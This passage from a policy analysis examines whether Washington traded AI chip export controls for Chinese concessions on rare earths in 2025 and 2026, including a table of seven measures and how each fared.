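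The outlook for Chinese chips is less certain. If Huawei's output hardly grows by 2028, as in the lower forecast, Chinese companies will keep wanting Nvidia's chips for training. In the optimistic scenario, they would need far fewer Nvidia chips by 2030.

Washington's leverage has shrunk faster than China's technical dependence, because Beijing has chosen to do without many of the chips it could buy. American controls on chipmaking equipment should give negotiators leverage for longer, unless the MATCH Act stops them from trading those controls.

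### Chip rules caught up in other disputes

The record on exposure is more mixed. In 2025 and 2026, seven American chip measures came under pressure from the trade dispute, or at least came up in connection with it.

| Measure | What happened | Evidence of a link to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on Ascend chips, May 2025 | Kept | China complained that it endangered the talks |
| Letters on chip-design software, May 2025 | Dropped after about five weeks | Both governments described an exchange |
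| Licence requirement that stopped H20 sales, April 2025 | Eased after three months | Lutnick said there was a link; MOFCOM denied it |
| New controls on chipmaking equipment, July 2025 | Delayed | Press reports and one researcher's judgement |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Suspended after six weeks | Both governments listed it in the Busan deal |
| Restrictions on Blackwell chips, October 2025 | Kept | Trump considered raising them with Xi, but advisers objected |
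| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Kept | China said it violated the leaders' consensus |

Washington dropped or eased three measures, apparently delayed one and kept three. Only the software letters and the affiliates rule can be called trades without much dispute. The table omits the H200 because neither government has named a Chinese concession made in exchange for it. It also omits the restrictions that Washington reportedly shelved in February 2026, because they did not concern AI chips.

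The number of delays may be higher, because a government has to announce that it is withdrawing a rule but can decide not to issue one without telling anybody. The evidence for the July 2025 delay is Just Security's mention of a reported freeze on new controls before the Stockholm talks, and the opinion of the researcher in Export Compliance Daily that officials were avoiding equipment controls for fear of harming a trade deal.

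China's restraint in November 2026 is the best evidence that a chip dispute need not spread. China had responded to American technology controls with new mineral restrictions in December 2024, and its new restrictions in October 2025 were at least partly a response to such controls. By early December 2026, this one case of restraint had lasted less than a month.

The motive for China's restraint matters as much as the count. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Beijing blamed the new restrictions partly on divisions inside the administration. It therefore had reason to protect its relationship with Trump and should "negotiate night and day" with friendly officials before the December G20 summit. If China hopes to soften the rule through such talks, its restraint may be an early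 stage of another bargain. Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher who spoke of patience, also told The Straits Times, "We do have many options."

### Whether separation is still possible

A supporter of linkage could accept all this and reply that Washington no longer has a choice. Both governments now use whatever leverage they have, and the main parts of the truce expire on the same day in January. If the United States refused to bargain over chip rules, it would give up its own leverage and still face China's.

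This is only partly right, because a government controls what it offers but not what the other side threatens. Washington can refuse to negotiate over a chip rule, and China can still hold back gallium in response. But the refusal affects whether the threat is worth making. Beijing has a reason to create mineral shortages if it expects each one to produce an American concession. If it expects no concessions, it would lose export sales and push customers towards other suppliers with nothing in return.

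The events of 2025 fit that argument reasonably well. After winning the withdrawal of the software letters in July, China announced much wider mineral controls in October and secured the suspension of the affiliates rule. But these events also fit another explanation. The affiliates rule was a large new restriction, and China might have retaliated against it whatever had happened in London.

The events of November 2026 suggest that the subjects can be partly separated even after two such bargains. But neither government had promised to keep them apart, so either could link them again in January.

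On American rules, therefore, the critics have the stronger argument about exposure. Washington can require a location check on exported Nvidia chips without China's agreement, and trading it away would encourage more pressure. Huawei's chips have no such check, so refusing every trade would protect nothing. The difficulty with those chips is finding a concession that Beijing would accept and Washington could keep providing.

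### Why the cases differ

The age of the measures explains some of the pattern. Each one that Washington dropped or eased was less than 100 days old, so officials could return to the earlier position and present the change as de-escalation. But Washington kept the Ascend guidance and the remote access rule, which were also new.

Urgency doesn't fully explain it either. American factories were short of magnets in June 2025, when Washington gave up the software letters, and China threatened wider shortages in October. In November 2026 the United States still wanted more rare earths but did not face another sudden loss of magnets. But Washington kept the Ascend guidance through the worst of the 2025 shortage. It may have been able to because the software letters were easier to concede.

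Support inside the administration seems to have mattered too. Most of Trump's senior advisers opposed offering Blackwell chips, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the remote access rule. China Money Network reports that the State Department also helped draft it. By contrast, the Commerce Department had imposed some of the May 2025 controls without consulting agencies that usually take part. The affiliates rule does not fit this pattern, because BIS had consulted four departments before issuing it.

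The older cases are weaker guides because in 2025 the president could adjust both the terms and the reward. Congress controlled both in the Soviet trade case, and in the Taiwan case China was punishing events that Washington could not undo.

Almost any of these explanations can be made to fit so few cases. Washington dropped, eased or delayed four of the seven chip measures. A standard 95% confidence interval, which assumes independent cases, would put the long-run rate of such changes between about 18% and 90%. These cases were not independent, because many of the same officials negotiated throughout and each deal shaped the next. Classifying the H20 or the equipment delay differently would also change the count.

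Trump and Xi made all of the 2025 and 2026 bargains, and their relationship may account for much of the result. García Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option". A president who refused to discuss chip controls, or a Chinese leader who cared less about stable relations before a party congress, might have produced a different outcome even with the same dependence on magnets and chips.
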